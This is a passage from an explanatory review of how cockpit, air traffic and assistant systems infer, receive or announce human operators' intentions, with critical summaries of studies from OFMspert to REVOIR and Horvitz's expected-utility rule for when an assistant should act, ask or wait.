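| PM starts sending data | Adds the goal of controlling PM's mission, with tasks for checking the data on arrival, the data at the equipment endpoints, and the hardware |
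| GEO starts sending data | Adds the same goal and tasks for GEO |
| The operator opens the main telemetry page | Attaches this action to checking the arriving data for both satellites |
| She opens the page for the gateway computer | Attaches it to checking the endpoints for both satellites |
| RUP2, a recording computer that PM is using, fails | Adds a plan to replace it, with four tasks: look for a spare that is free now, find out how long PM will need it, check that nobody has booked it, and enter the replacement command |
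| She opens the main telemetry page again | Attaches it to three tasks: checking the data for each satellite and finding out how long PM needs the spare |
| She opens the schedule for RUP1, a computer of the same kind | Attaches it to checking that nobody has booked the spare |
| She opens the schedule for NAS5, a communication line | Finds no current task that this could serve |

The program added each set of tasks as soon as an event required them, before the operator acted. It inferred her likely intentions from the situation, then used her actions to identify which ones she was pursuing.

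When an action could serve several tasks, OFMspert attached it to all of them. It therefore counted both satellites as checked when the operator opened the telemetry page, although she might have looked at only one. This policy makes unjustified reminders less likely, but it can also hide a real omission.

OFMspert put the look at NAS5 on a list of unexplained actions rather than treating it as a mistake, and returned to the list later in case a new event or action explained it. To find missing actions, the program checked which tasks had actions attached to them, at set times and whenever an event ended an activity. If the operator looked up the wrong equipment and then forgot about RUP2, the task of entering the replacement command would have no actions attached. The original program only wrote this finding to a file. ALLY, a later version that could also operate the equipment, used such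 checks to remind operators of events they seemed to have overlooked.

ALLY also offered to finish incomplete work. If an operator asked it to find a replacement for a failed computer, ALLY reported what it had found and offered to install the replacement. The operator could accept or refuse the offer, or interrupt ALLY during a task.

### How often OFMspert agreed with people

Patricia Jones, who helped to program OFMspert, tested its interpretations in two studies for her master's thesis. In one, a human expert read the computer logs of three sessions from each of ten operators and judged the purpose of every action. The expert and OFMspert had much the same evidence, since neither could ask the operators. In the other study, two new operators worked through seven sessions while explaining aloud why they took each action, and the experimenter asked "Why?" when they forgot. Jones then compared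 their explanations with the program's.

The table shows, for a selection of actions, how often OFMspert's interpretation matched the person's.

| Operator's action | Agreement with the expert | Agreement with the operators' own explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Configure equipment for a satellite | 100% | 100% |
| Release the equipment afterwards | 97% | 100% |
| Replace a failed component | 75% | 95% |
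| Reconfigure after a scheduling failure | 91% | 61% |
| Open the main telemetry page | 96% | 70% |
| Open an equipment schedule | 22% | 90% |
| Open the events page | 18% | 54% |
| Open the page of pending items | 17% | 33% |

Mitchell considers these results favourable, and they are good for most commands that change the equipment. But those commands are also the easiest to interpret. An operator who types the command to configure a satellite's equipment almost certainly has one purpose, whereas she might open a schedule for several reasons. OFMspert had no category for browsing or planning ahead, so when an operator looked at a page to prepare for a later event, the system assigned either no purpose or the wrong one. Mitchell attributes many of the mismatches to this gap.

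The figures for equipment schedules differ so much that they raise doubts about the method. The two studies used different operators, who may have opened the schedules for different reasons. The expert may also have misjudged what the operators were doing. Or the instruction to justify every action may have led operators to name a definite task when they were just looking around. The figures don't show which of these explanations is right.

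In a separate experiment, an operator working with ALLY controlled the system about as well as two human operators working together. This is a more practical test than agreement with an expert, but it provides little evidence of how well ALLY recognized intentions, because ALLY did much of its work after the operator had delegated a task by clicking a button. A program with the same buttons and no model of the operator's intentions could have done that part too.

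### The 1987 architecture and the Pilot's Associate

Also in 1987, William Rouse, Norman Geddes and Renwick Curry published an architecture for intelligent interfaces to complex systems. Its three main functions were managing the information that the operator sees, monitoring for errors, and adapting the amount of help. All three used a model that estimated the operator's activities, awareness, intentions, mental resources and performance.

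Suppose a pilot shuts down one of his two engines. The information manager would show him the procedure for flying on the other, the error monitor would check that he had shut down the right one, and the aiding function might take over the radio if he was too busy. But each function would have to behave differently if he had shut the engine down on purpose to practise for an emergency. Error monitoring is the hardest of these functions, because an action that departs from the expected plan may be a slip or the start of a new plan.

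In *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, McCoy and Boys worked out how the US Air Force's Pilot's Associate might identify a pilot's intentions. The programme aimed to help fighter pilots with a group of expert systems that would monitor the aircraft, assess the situation, and plan the mission and tactics. Another expert system would manage the flow of information between these systems and the pilot.

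Engineers already used models to predict a pilot's behaviour and workload when designing cockpits. Such a model starts from a situation, works out what that situation demands of the pilot, chooses a plan and a procedure, and ends with the pilot's actions. McCoy and Boys proposed running the model in reverse during flight. The program would observe an action, identify the procedure it belonged to, and infer the purpose and situation that had led to it.

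If an action fitted a procedure that the program had already inferred, the program's confidence in that inference would increase. If it didn't, the program might have inferred the wrong procedure, or the pilot might have started another one at the same time. The pilot might also have left out a step, or the aircraft might have failed to show him something he needed. The program would need context to tell these cases apart, because help with a forgotten step would be useless to a pilot who had changed his plan. For example, if he opened the aircraft systems menu just after signs of engine trouble, he probably wanted the detailed engine page.

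McCoy and Boys describe a design and report no test of it with pilots.

### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate applied these ideas to attack and scout helicopters in a five-year, 80-million-dollar research programme. Its software combined sensor data into a single picture, assessed the enemy and the state of the helicopter, and ran six planners, including ones for routes, communications and attack. Its Cockpit Information Manager then selected what to show the two crew members.

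Before takeoff, the system received a network of the mission's tasks. During the flight, it marked tasks as active, expected or complete based on the pilots' actions and events around them. An intent estimator checked for signs that the crew had left the plan. Miller gives the example of small-arms fire, which the helicopter's sensors could not detect. If the pilot swerved, swung a weapon round and made certain radio calls, the estimator could match this pattern to a stored template and infer that the crew were reacting to an enemy.

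In response to the inferred task, "actions on contact", the manager brought up pages for the sensors, the tactical map and the flight instruments, replaced navigation symbols on the map with threat symbols, and zoomed in on the area around the enemy. It also moved pop-up windows so that they did not cover anything important. It searched for better arrangements until time ran out, then used the best one it had found. Its scoring penalised arrangements that put information where the pilots did not expect it.

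Four small buttons on each pilot's instrument panel showed some of these inferences: the current phase of the mission, the pilot's main task, the copilot's main task and the system's own main task. A pilot could press them to replace a wrong inference with the right task.

In February and March 1998, eight Army pilots in four crews tested the system in a full mission simulator at Boeing. The pilots averaged almost 11 hours of training in the simulator and 14 in the classroom. Each crew then flew 14 short scenarios and four realistic missions of an hour or more, half of them with the associate and half without. The helicopter had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment in both conditions, and the experimenters varied which condition came first in the full missions.

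The pilots reported less workload with the associate, scoring 46 on a standard questionnaire against 57 without it, a statistically significant difference. They felt less mental, physical and time pressure and reported less effort. They also rated themselves about half a point more effective, on a five-point scale, across four kinds of mission task. But their ratings of their own performance on the workload questionnaire did not differ significantly.

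The system tracked intentions imperfectly. The pilots said that it frequently recognised their intention to react to an enemy (4.15 on a scale where 4 means "frequently" and 5 "always"), but that it sometimes inferred this intention when they meant to fly on past the threat (2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then"). Their rating of how often they had to override or correct the displays also fell between "seldom" and "now and then". All eight still left every display function on throughout the full missions, although they were free to turn any off.

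The workload result is limited evidence that estimating the pilots' intentions helped. The experiment compared a helicopter with the whole associate to one without it, so the planners and the combined sensor picture may have produced much of the benefit. The intent estimator worked for only one task, actions on contact, and the simulated system could not reallocate tasks between the pilots and the automation. The measures were the pilots' own opinions, and Miller was still analysing the data on their performance.

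### Why perfect inference might not be accepted

The task buttons received an average usefulness rating of 4.25 out of 5, where 4 meant "of considerable use". In *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition*, Funk and Miller suggested that this might help explain why users had been reluctant to accept earlier systems. They thought they had made the Air Force's Pilot's Associate too autonomous, and argued that pilots might reject even a system that always inferred their intentions correctly.

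Their argument starts from research on airline crews, which had found that a "strong but silent" colleague, who does things well without saying what he is doing, is bad for the team. A system that silently infers a pilot's intention and rearranges the cockpit behaves like this colleague. It spares the pilot the work of giving instructions, but it does things she did not expect.

The user of an advice-giving system cannot tell whether its advice is right on a particular occasion. In Funk and Miller's example, a driver agrees with someone that they need milk, and her navigation system then tells her to turn right. The advice is correct if the system overheard the conversation and is taking her to the shop, but it may still be directing her home. Unless it shows that it has changed the destination, she has no good reason to follow the advice, even if the system inferred her intention correctly.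 Funk and Miller therefore wanted people to be able to state their intentions to such a system, correct it, and see that it had accepted the correction.

The example is convincing but limited, because people accept some automation that acts without explanation. Drivers, for instance, rarely ask why their anti-lock brakes activate. But those brakes have one fixed purpose, whereas a cockpit assistant has many that change during the flight, so its users have much more to be unsure about.

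The simulator data provide only weak support for the argument. The rating shows that the pilots valued the task buttons, but no crew flew with the associate without the buttons, so nobody knows whether the pilots would have liked the rest of the system less without them. Funk and Miller say only that the buttons may have influenced the other results, and Miller gives the system's predictability as another possible reason pilots tolerated its mistakes.

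The pilots also never used a system that made no mistakes. Buttons for correcting an inference are most useful when inferences are sometimes wrong, so their popularity in 1998 does not show that pilots would want them in a perfect system. To test whether they would, an experimenter could brief crews on exactly what to do, feed those intentions directly to the associate, and have half the crews fly without the buttons.

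### Helicopter associates that hold back

Axel Schulte's group at the Bundeswehr University Munich addresses the risk of too much autonomy differently, by making the associate help as little as possible. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes a system for military helicopters whose crews also direct several drones from the cockpit. The commander has to follow events in several places at once, so the pilot flying has more to do alone.

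The associate has a plan for the mission and a model of the tasks in each part of it. It infers what each pilot is doing from button presses, control inputs, speech and gaze. It then checks for planned tasks that a pilot has neglected, periods when he will have too much to do, and sudden events such as a system failure.

To predict overload, the associate stores the demands of each task in eight categories. Looking at a map and reading text fall into different categories, for example, as do using the hands and speaking. When a pilot does two tasks at once, the associate combines their demands and adds extra demand if the tasks compete for the same mental resource. It can therefore predict an overload and identify which tasks are causing it.

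| Situation | What the associate does |
|---|---|
| The crew are already dealing with the problem | Stays out of the way |
| They are not, but could cope with it | Draws their attention to it with a message and highlighting |
| They could not cope with it on top of their other tasks | Simplifies the work, for example by offering a solution they can accept with one button |
| They could not cope with it and the risk is high | Does the task itself and announces this aloud |

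In one simulated flight, a pilot took off in a heavily loaded helicopter as enemy troops approached. He had not completed the after-takeoff checklist, which also turns on the helicopter's electronic defences. His gaze showed that he was trying to find his position on the map during the difficult takeoff. Reading the map and flying both relied heavily on his ability to take in spatial information, so the associate completed the checklist for him. He rated its support 6 out of 7 and the clarity of its choice of help 5 out of 7.

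Brand and Schulte tested the associate with a small number of trained military helicopter pilots and examined 45 of its interventions in detail. The pilots found 87% of the interventions useful and thought the type of help suited the situation in 93%, but they clearly understood what type of help they were getting in only 78%. They felt that the system took over too much in 11% and did too little in 14%. These results are consistent with Funk and Miller's view that appropriate help can still leave people unsure about it. Brand and Schulte suggest that the system should announce in advance how it will divide the work.

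According to Brand and Schulte, the associate prevented the loss of the simulated helicopter several times, for example by extending the landing gear at the last moment. But they had no comparison flights without the associate, so they cannot say how often the crews would have noticed the problem in time. They call the study exploratory because they could recruit only a few expert pilots and could not reproduce such complex missions exactly.

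This associate recognises what a pilot is doing but uses the mission plan to determine what the pilot should be doing. If the pilot deliberately skips a planned task because the situation has changed, the associate may treat the task as neglected. Künzel and Schulte (2023) address this weakness in *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance*. They point out that an assistant that depends on the plan may no longer be able to help when unexpected changes make the plan obsolete.

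Künzel and Schulte's proposed system would infer the pilot's current goal by finding plans that could explain his actions, much as Ramírez and Geffner's program does. It would use a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions when both the present situation and the results of the actions are uncertain. If the pilot turned away from the planned route, the assistant could then infer for itself that he was pursuing a new goal, instead of treating the turn as a failure to follow the old one. Künzel and Schulte had not yet built these functions or added them to their simulator when they published the concept, so it lacks the pilot ratings that support the 2021 system.

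## Stating intentions instead of inferring them

A pilot who turns away from the planned route could tell the automated assistant that he is diverting, so that it does not have to infer this from the turn. Automation can also tell the pilot its intentions, as when a display shows what the autopilot will do next. In both cases, direct communication replaces some of the inference with other work.

### Giving the machine half a plan

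AMANDA is an experimental system for air traffic controllers, built by Debernard's group at the University of Valenciennes. Its predecessor, SPECTRA, solved conflicts in its own way, which could clash with the controller's. With AMANDA, the controller decides how to solve a conflict and the machine works out the details. In 2002, Hoc and Debernard justified this division by arguing that a controller can convey her intention with little effort as a schematic plan. For example, "Make this one go behind that one" rules out most of the solutions she would object to, and leaves open when the aircraft should turn and by how much.

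In *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems*, Debernard, Guiost and colleagues (2009) studied what such a plan should contain by having six teams of three controllers manage simulated traffic without machine help. Each team had a planning controller and two radar controllers. Each radar controller could give orders only to his own aircraft, so the two had to cooperate. In one exchange, a controller told his colleague to look at two aircraft, AFR and IEA. Ten seconds later, the colleague proposed turning AFR behind IEA. They had defined a problem and chosen a strategy without mentioning a heading or a time.

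Controllers volunteered information in 58% of the remarks the researchers coded and requested it in 15%. Most disagreements ended with one controller imposing his view, which is quick. When controllers did negotiate, it was mostly about strategy. That is a good reason to leave strategy to them, since it seems to be the part of the work they most want a say in.

AMANDA turns this kind of exchange into a procedure. A program called STAR does the calculations, and everyone works from a shared screen.

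1. The controllers mark a cluster, which contains at least two aircraft in conflict and any others that could get in the way of a solution.
2. They add a directive, such as "turn AFR365 behind AAL347".
3. STAR calculates a set of paths that fit the directive. It chooses one by weighing the controllers' preferences, the distance between the aircraft, the number of orders and the size of the deviation.
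4. It displays the path along with a timed order, such as a turn of 30 degrees to the left at 22:35.
5. If the new path would cause a conflict with another aircraft, STAR adds that aircraft to the cluster as a warning.
6. The controllers can accept the solution, add directives, restrict where the turn may happen, or tell STAR to ignore the extra aircraft because they will handle it themselves.
7. If they delegate the order, STAR waits until the right moment, checks again for conflicts and sends it.

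In the earlier case of three aircraft, the controller would put A, B and C in one cluster and tell STAR to turn B behind A. STAR would then not propose turning A into C's path. If she overlooked C and told STAR to turn A behind B, STAR would calculate the turn, find the new conflict and add C to the cluster. She would see why her plan had failed, but STAR could not discuss it with her. Debernard and colleagues thought building real negotiation into a machine was still very difficult, so the controllers "negotiate" by adding directives and constraints until they like the result.

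### Six controllers with twice the usual traffic

Three pairs of professional controllers later tried AMANDA for two days each, handling about twice the normal number of aircraft. Each pair worked under three arrangements, in a different order. In one, they had the shared screen but STAR was off. In another, the planning controller marked the clusters and chose the strategies, and the radar controller accepted, changed or refused what STAR produced from them. In the third, the planning controller marked the clusters, but the radar controller chose the strategies.

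Radar controllers reported significantly more workload when they had to state their own strategies than when STAR was off. When the planning controller stated the strategies instead, workload did not differ significantly from either of the other arrangements. Debernard and colleagues consider this the best division of labour. Their data support the weaker conclusion that busy people should not also have to explain their strategies to a machine, since no arrangement clearly reduced workload below its level without STAR.

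The controllers made clusters for 93% of the conflicts. With STAR on, they added a directive or a timed order to 75% of the clusters and delegated 63% of those, but they delegated only 24% completely. They often let STAR turn an aircraft off its route, then sent it back themselves earlier than STAR would have. STAR kept aircraft at least 12 nautical miles apart, while the standard was 6. A directive to pass behind another aircraft does not specify how much room to leave, so STAR used its own figure, and the controllers disagreed with that figure. The wide margin also helps explain why aircraft usually used 1–2% less fuel with STAR off.

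Three pairs are too few for firm conclusions. The controllers also found the interface awkward, because entering a directive took too many steps and more effort than telling a colleague the plan. Every arrangement included the shared screen, so the experiment cannot show how much the screen helped. The designers evidently valued it, because the follow-up project, *AMANDA V3*, was meant to extend it to controllers in neighbouring sectors.

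### Playbook

Christopher Miller, who had worked on the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, developed a similar idea with the psychologist Raja Parasuraman for people who direct several unmanned vehicles. They called it Playbook, after the book of set moves a sports team learns. A coach names a play, and the players work out their own movements within it. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five kinds of instruction, which a supervisor can combine.

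| What the supervisor states | Example from a drone mission | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Put this airfield out of action | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | Fly an airfield-denial mission | Follow the plan, or report that it can't |
| Something to avoid | Don't fly through this valley | Avoid it, or report that it can't |
| Something to include | Meet at this point afterwards | Include it, or report that it can't |
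| Priorities | Secrecy matters more than speed | Choose the actions that serve the priorities best |

A prototype for planning drone missions let the user choose a type of plan and state what it should include. If she chose airfield denial, the program already had the outline of such a mission, which involves flying in, attacking and flying out, and perhaps attacking air defences. She had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. She could then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to an automatic planner, or go on to specify the formation, the altitude or the individual aircraft. The planner reported when no workable plan fitted her instructions, for instance because the target was beyond the aircraft's range. She could produce a plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections.

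Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple form of Playbook in three experiments, reported in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*. Participants directed up to eight simulated robots that tried to capture the flag of an opposing team of the same size. Depending on the interface, they could order a ready-made play, steer robots by marking points on a map, or do both.

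In one experiment, missions with the delegation interface succeeded more often and took less time when participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In another, people did best when they could switch freely between plays and manual control, although they reported slightly more workload. The last experiment compared eight interfaces, and the flexible ones were better when people directed four robots but not when they directed eight robots. Perhaps people directing eight robots had no attention left for choosing how to instruct each one.

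These experiments are good evidence that people benefit, up to a point, from being able to give both broad and detailed orders. They only compare ways of giving orders, so they do not show whether an operator would do better with a machine that tried to infer what she wanted.

### Stating priorities to an airliner's assistant

In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues describe a 2024 design for an assistant that helps airline pilots find a new route or destination in bad weather. The pilot selects a point on a triangle to rank three aims, without having to name a route: passenger comfort, airline profitability and "pilot cognitive comfort", which concerns the demands on the pilots' mental capacity. Safety is not one of the choices. The assistant proposes only routes that meet its safety requirements and displays safety as a grey bar fixed at 100%.

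These aims are called intentions in the design, but they are closer to the priorities in Miller's list. A pilot who puts passenger comfort first has told the assistant how to compare routes, but has not yet committed himself to one. He can form an intention when he sees the routes.

Six airline pilots, averaging about 9,000 flying hours, worked through a mock-up of a flight from Marseille to Munich and tried three versions of the assistant. One offered three routes that did as well as possible on the pilot's top priority. Another offered a single route when the weather threat was minor. The third offered two compromise routes, one that spread the losses on the lower priorities evenly and one that weighed those losses against the gain on the top priority.

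The pilots rated all three versions as useful, but liked the one with three routes best and the one with a single route least. Hentati and colleagues had expected the single route to be better than the three. Pilots decided quickly when they had only one route, and may sometimes have accepted it just because it was offered. They understood the priorities of passenger comfort and profitability well, but found the one about their own mental effort hard to interpret.

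The study involved only six pilots and no simulator flights, so its findings can guide a designer but can't establish that the assistant improves decisions. It also can't show what stating priorities contributed, because all three versions used the triangle.

### Less work or fewer surprises

AMANDA and Playbook are mainly adaptable systems, in which the user decides how the machine should adjust to the situation. In an adaptive system, the machine decides, usually by inferring what the user needs. Funk and Miller take the distinction from Reinhard Oppermann, who found in the 1990s that people typically use only a small part of what an adaptable system offers. Learning to change the settings and then changing them takes effort, so people put up with settings that suit them badly.

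Funk and Miller argue that an adaptive system, which seems to solve this problem, creates another. They relate three quantities: how well the system adapts to the situation, how much work the user does, and how unpredictable the system is to her. For a given level of adaptation, the less the user adjusts, the more the machine must adjust, and the more often it will do something she did not expect. An unexpected adjustment counts as unpredictable even if it was the right one.

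For example, suppose a flight calls for 40 changes to the cockpit displays. A pilot who makes them all himself is never surprised by a change, but has 40 extra tasks. If the machine makes them all, he may wonder up to 40 times why a page has changed. If he makes the ten that matter most to him and leaves the other 30 to the machine, he has some extra work and may still be surprised. Funk and Miller conclude that probably no adaptive system can both save work and be perfectly predictable in a complex setting.

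Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure the three quantities. The argument also describes a particular user at a particular time. A pilot who has seen the engine page appear after every engine warning will come to expect it, so the change becomes less surprising. Similarly, naming a play in Playbook takes little effort and produces a largely predictable result because the designers and users agreed on its meaning beforehand, but this helps only in situations for which somebody has written a play.

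### Machines that announce what they will do

A machine can also become more predictable by showing what it is about to do. Before anyone sends the order, AMANDA draws the path an aircraft will follow. The crew task display in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate showed its estimate of what each pilot was doing. Reading such displays takes some of the attention that automation was meant to save. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, points out that a machine can't save people mental work if they have to keep track of everything it is doing and why. He proposes that what the person has delegated should determine what the machine reports. For example, a drone told to avoid a valley might report only if it could not avoid the valley.

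Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, tested whether a machine helps the people working alongside it by announcing its intentions. They recruited 60 people online to play a version of *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many dishes as they can. A simple planning program controlled the other cook. Half the participants saw information about the program's distal, proximal and motor intentions. Making a tomato and onion soup would be a distal intention, fetching the next onion a proximal one, and stepping to the left a motor one. Everyone played 50 games of 50 seconds each and then filled in a questionnaire.

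| Measure | Effect of showing the program's intentions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the program | Higher | 0.028 |
| How much the program seemed to contribute | Higher | 0.019 |
| How smoothly the two worked together | Higher, but not significantly | 0.056 |
| Quality of the working relationship | No significant difference | not given |
| Game score | No significant difference | 0.370 |
| Number of keys the participant pressed | Lower | 0.046 |

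A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the information had no effect. The researchers counted any p-value below 0.05 as significant. They made four comparisons from the questionnaire alone, which increases the risk that at least one would appear significant by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0125, and neither trust nor perceived contribution would be significant at that level. The results are suggestive, but the study needs to be repeated.

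The increase in trust, if real, is not clearly a benefit, because the teams did not score any better. People may have trusted the program too little before, or they may have ended up trusting it too much. Participants who saw the intentions also credited the program with a larger share of the work, but the difference was smaller in a count of useful actions. Le Guillou and colleagues treat this perceived contribution as a sign that people found the program more acceptable, but they did not measure acceptance directly.

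The game gave people little reason to coordinate. Scores were higher when the program contributed less, which suggests that participants often did better by cooking for themselves. Knowing a partner's intentions should matter more when neither can do the job alone. Participants also saw all three levels of intention together, so the experiment cannot show which level had an effect.

### Motion that reveals its goal

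A robot can also show its intentions by how it moves. In 2013, the roboticist Anca Dragan and her colleagues distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what a person would expect if she already knew the robot's goal, while legible motion lets her infer the goal quickly.

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot wants the right-hand cup. A person watching can judge each possible goal by the detour the robot would be making if that were its goal:

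P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−β × detour)

The detour is the distance the hand has already travelled, plus the distance still to go, minus the shortest distance from the start. This is the noisily rational model again, but now the person is the observer. With equal priors and β at 0.3 per centimetre, she would give the right-hand cup a probability of 0.79 when a hand moving straight towards it is halfway there. If the hand instead swings out to 12 cm on the right before coming back in, which makes the whole movement only about 2 cm longer, the probability at the same stage is 0.95.

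The swing helps a person who does not know which cup the robot is reaching for. Someone who has just asked for the right-hand cup may find it odd, and a much wider swing could suggest that the robot is reaching for something else or malfunctioning. Legible motion is meant to make intentions easier to recognize, but it is not quite direct communication, since the person still has to infer the goal. It is useful when the person is already watching the robot and has no time to read a display.

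### What people leave out

Stating an intention takes time and attention, as AMANDA's radar controllers found. People also leave out what seems obvious. Miller gives the example of a supervisor who orders an airfield-denial mission for a drone that is already in the air. The standard mission begins with a takeoff, and she probably wouldn't think to mention that this drone doesn't need one. A human pilot would know to skip that step, but the program has to work it out by comparing the stated plan with the present situation.

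Sometimes a person can't state an intention because she hasn't formed one. Debernard and colleagues observe that a controller's decision usually starts as a rough strategy and becomes definite only as she learns more about the traffic. If a system demands a full plan early, she must either invent details or wait. The airline pilots' preference for several routes may have a similar explanation. A pilot who ranks passenger comfort first may realize that he cares more about connections than he thought only when he sees that the smoothest route makes half the cabin miss theirs.

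A person may also change her mind and forget to announce it. In Funk and Miller's milk example, a navigation system that relies entirely on what the driver enters will keep directing her home until she remembers to update it. In AMANDA, STAR checks the traffic again before it sends an order, but this check cannot show that the controller has thought of a better solution. An old statement can be more misleading than an old guess if the machine treats statements as certain. A program that also monitors the person's actions might detect when they no longer fit her stated plan, but it would then be recognising intentions again.

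### Whether stated intentions still need an agent model

A machine can carry out some instructions without any model of the person giving them. If a pilot sets the autopilot to fly a heading of 270 degrees, it needs a definition of a heading but no information about the pilot. This is because the pilot has already worked out everything else, including why that heading will get him where he wants to go.

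AMANDA's directives take less effort to give because the controller leaves most of this out, so STAR needs a model of controllers to fill the gaps. STAR's designers took its ways of resolving conflicts from their earlier experiment with controllers, and it uses controllers' preferences to choose among the paths that fit a directive. The 12-mile margin was one case where this model was wrong. Playbook likewise depends on a task model that the supervisor and the machine share. Miller lists a language for giving instructions as a requirement for delegation, and considers it most important that both sides share that language.

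The same is true when the machine announces its intentions. A robot needs a model of how people interpret movements to plan a legible one, and the captain at Nagoya needed a model of the autopilots to make use of the mode shown on his display.

Direct communication changes which model the machine needs. To infer that a controller wants to turn B behind A, a machine would need to know a good deal about her and what she has noticed in the last few minutes. If she states the directive, the machine mainly needs to know what controllers generally mean by it. Designers can study that meaning in advance and test their model on other controllers. The same model can serve all of them until someone uses the words in an unusual way.

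## When to guess, when to ask and when to do nothing

When a person hasn't stated her intentions, a machine can act on its best guess, ask her, or do nothing. The airliner's assistant in the diversion example had to choose among these after the crew looked up the weather at a nearby airport. At that point, the probability of a weather diversion was 0.52. The right choice depends on how much a wrong action, a needless question or a missed chance to help would matter to the crew.

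*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule that takes these consequences into account. Horvitz had earlier worked on Lumière, the project behind the Office Assistant.

### Comparing the three options

The rule uses two utilities for each option, one if the user has the goal and one if she does not. A utility is a number from 0 to 1 for how good the result is for her. Suppose the assistant can load a route to the nearby airport into the flight computer. The utilities in this example are invented.

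| Option | The crew intend to divert for weather | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Load the route | 1 | 0 |
| Ask whether they want it | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The assistant weights each utility by the probability of its case and adds the two. If p is the probability that the crew intend to divert for weather, the expected utilities are:

Load the route: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Ask: 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.2p

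Do nothing: 0.4p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.4p

When p is 0.52, loading the route has an expected utility of 0.52, doing nothing 0.59 and asking 0.70, so the assistant should ask. It should do nothing when p is below 1/3, ask when p is between 1/3 and 0.75, and load the route when p is above 0.75. At each threshold, the options on either side are equally good.

If the assistant had no way to ask, a single threshold would separate acting from doing nothing:

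p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Here the harm of acting when the goal is absent is 0.8 in utility, and the benefit of acting when it is present is 0.6. The threshold is a probability of about 0.57, so at 0.52 the assistant would do nothing.

All these thresholds change with the situation. In an emergency, a lack of help harms the crew more, and so does the delay caused by a question. If the pilots are talking to air traffic control, any question is more disruptive.

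| Situation | Change in utilities | When asking is best |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flight | None | 0.33 to 0.75 |
| Urgent | If they want the route, asking falls to 0.6 and doing nothing to 0.2 | 0.33 to 0.60 |
| Pilots busy | Asking falls by 0.1 in both cases | 0.50 to 0.63 |
| Pilots very busy | Asking falls by 0.15 in both cases | Never |

Urgency narrows the range of probabilities in which the assistant should ask, but only because a question takes time. If the crew could answer instantly, urgency would only make doing nothing worse, so the assistant should start asking at a lower probability. When the pilots are very busy, the single threshold of 0.57 applies again, so the assistant should do nothing at a probability of 0.52.

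An assistant can also take a less specific action. After the crew ask about hospitals, the probability of a sick passenger is 0.64 and that of a weather diversion is 0.28, so neither is likely enough for the assistant to act on. But the probability that the crew will divert for one reason or the other is 0.92. With the same utilities, the assistant could list nearby airports without asking. Horvitz recommends this approach, in which a system does less but does it correctly.

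### Waiting for the right moment

Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program that helped people schedule meetings. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from its text how likely she was to want her calendar. It had learned this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to check. If it could not work out the day of the meeting, it showed the whole week.

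Doing nothing could also mean waiting. Horvitz's team measured how long several users spent on a message before calling up the scheduling service. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a limit, so LookOut delayed its offer until the user had probably finished reading. If the user ignored a question, LookOut's animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, and it did so sooner when the user was less likely to want help.

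Horvitz makes a good case for the calculation but offers little evidence of how well it works in an office. He gives no results from a trial of whether LookOut saved people time or annoyed them less than the Office Assistant.

### What a question is worth

The same calculation also gives the value of the crew's answer to a question. If the assistant could get an answer that was always correct, with no loss of utility from asking, it would load the route whenever the crew wanted it and otherwise do nothing. At a probability of 0.52 that the crew wants the route, the expected utility would be 0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.8, or about 0.90. Without the answer, the assistant's best option is to do nothing, which has an expected utility of 0.59, so the answer is worth 0.31. Asking scores 0.2 less than the ideal response in either case, so the assistant gains 0.11 by asking.

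At a probability of 0.9, the answer is worth only 0.08, because the assistant would load the route anyway and would nearly always be right. An answer has value only if it could change what the assistant does. Suppose the nearest airport has both good weather and a good hospital. Learning why the crew are diverting would remove much of the assistant's uncertainty, but the answer would be worth nothing because the assistant would load the same route either way.

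Many programs don't account for this difference and ask whatever question reduces their uncertainty most. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an alternative for assistants that run on language models. The model generates several interpretations of what the user might mean and weights each one. It simulates how the user would answer a possible question under each interpretation and estimates how well it could act after each answer. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

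One test used a simulated kitchen with over 230 objects, where the assistant prepared meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59% of the preferences of users like those in the examples and 56% of the preferences of new users. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions in this kitchen satisfied about 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than a program that asked at every opportunity, but the examples may account for that lead. Without them, REVOIR only matched this program, though it asked an eleventh as many questions.

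These results support choosing questions by their value, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested only with simulated users, who answer every question and never get irritated. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only with a follow-up, such as asking whether anyone is ill before asking how soon they need a hospital.

### Asking only about ties

Collagen, a program for building software assistants and tutors, avoids most of these calculations by settling in advance which explanations to prefer. Lesh, Rich and Sidner (2000), in *Collaborating with Focused and Unfocused Users Under Imperfect Communication*, designed its method for users who mostly finish one thing before starting another. Given an action, Collagen tries these types of explanation in order:

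1. The user is continuing her current subtask or, if she has finished it, starting the next subtask or a new task.
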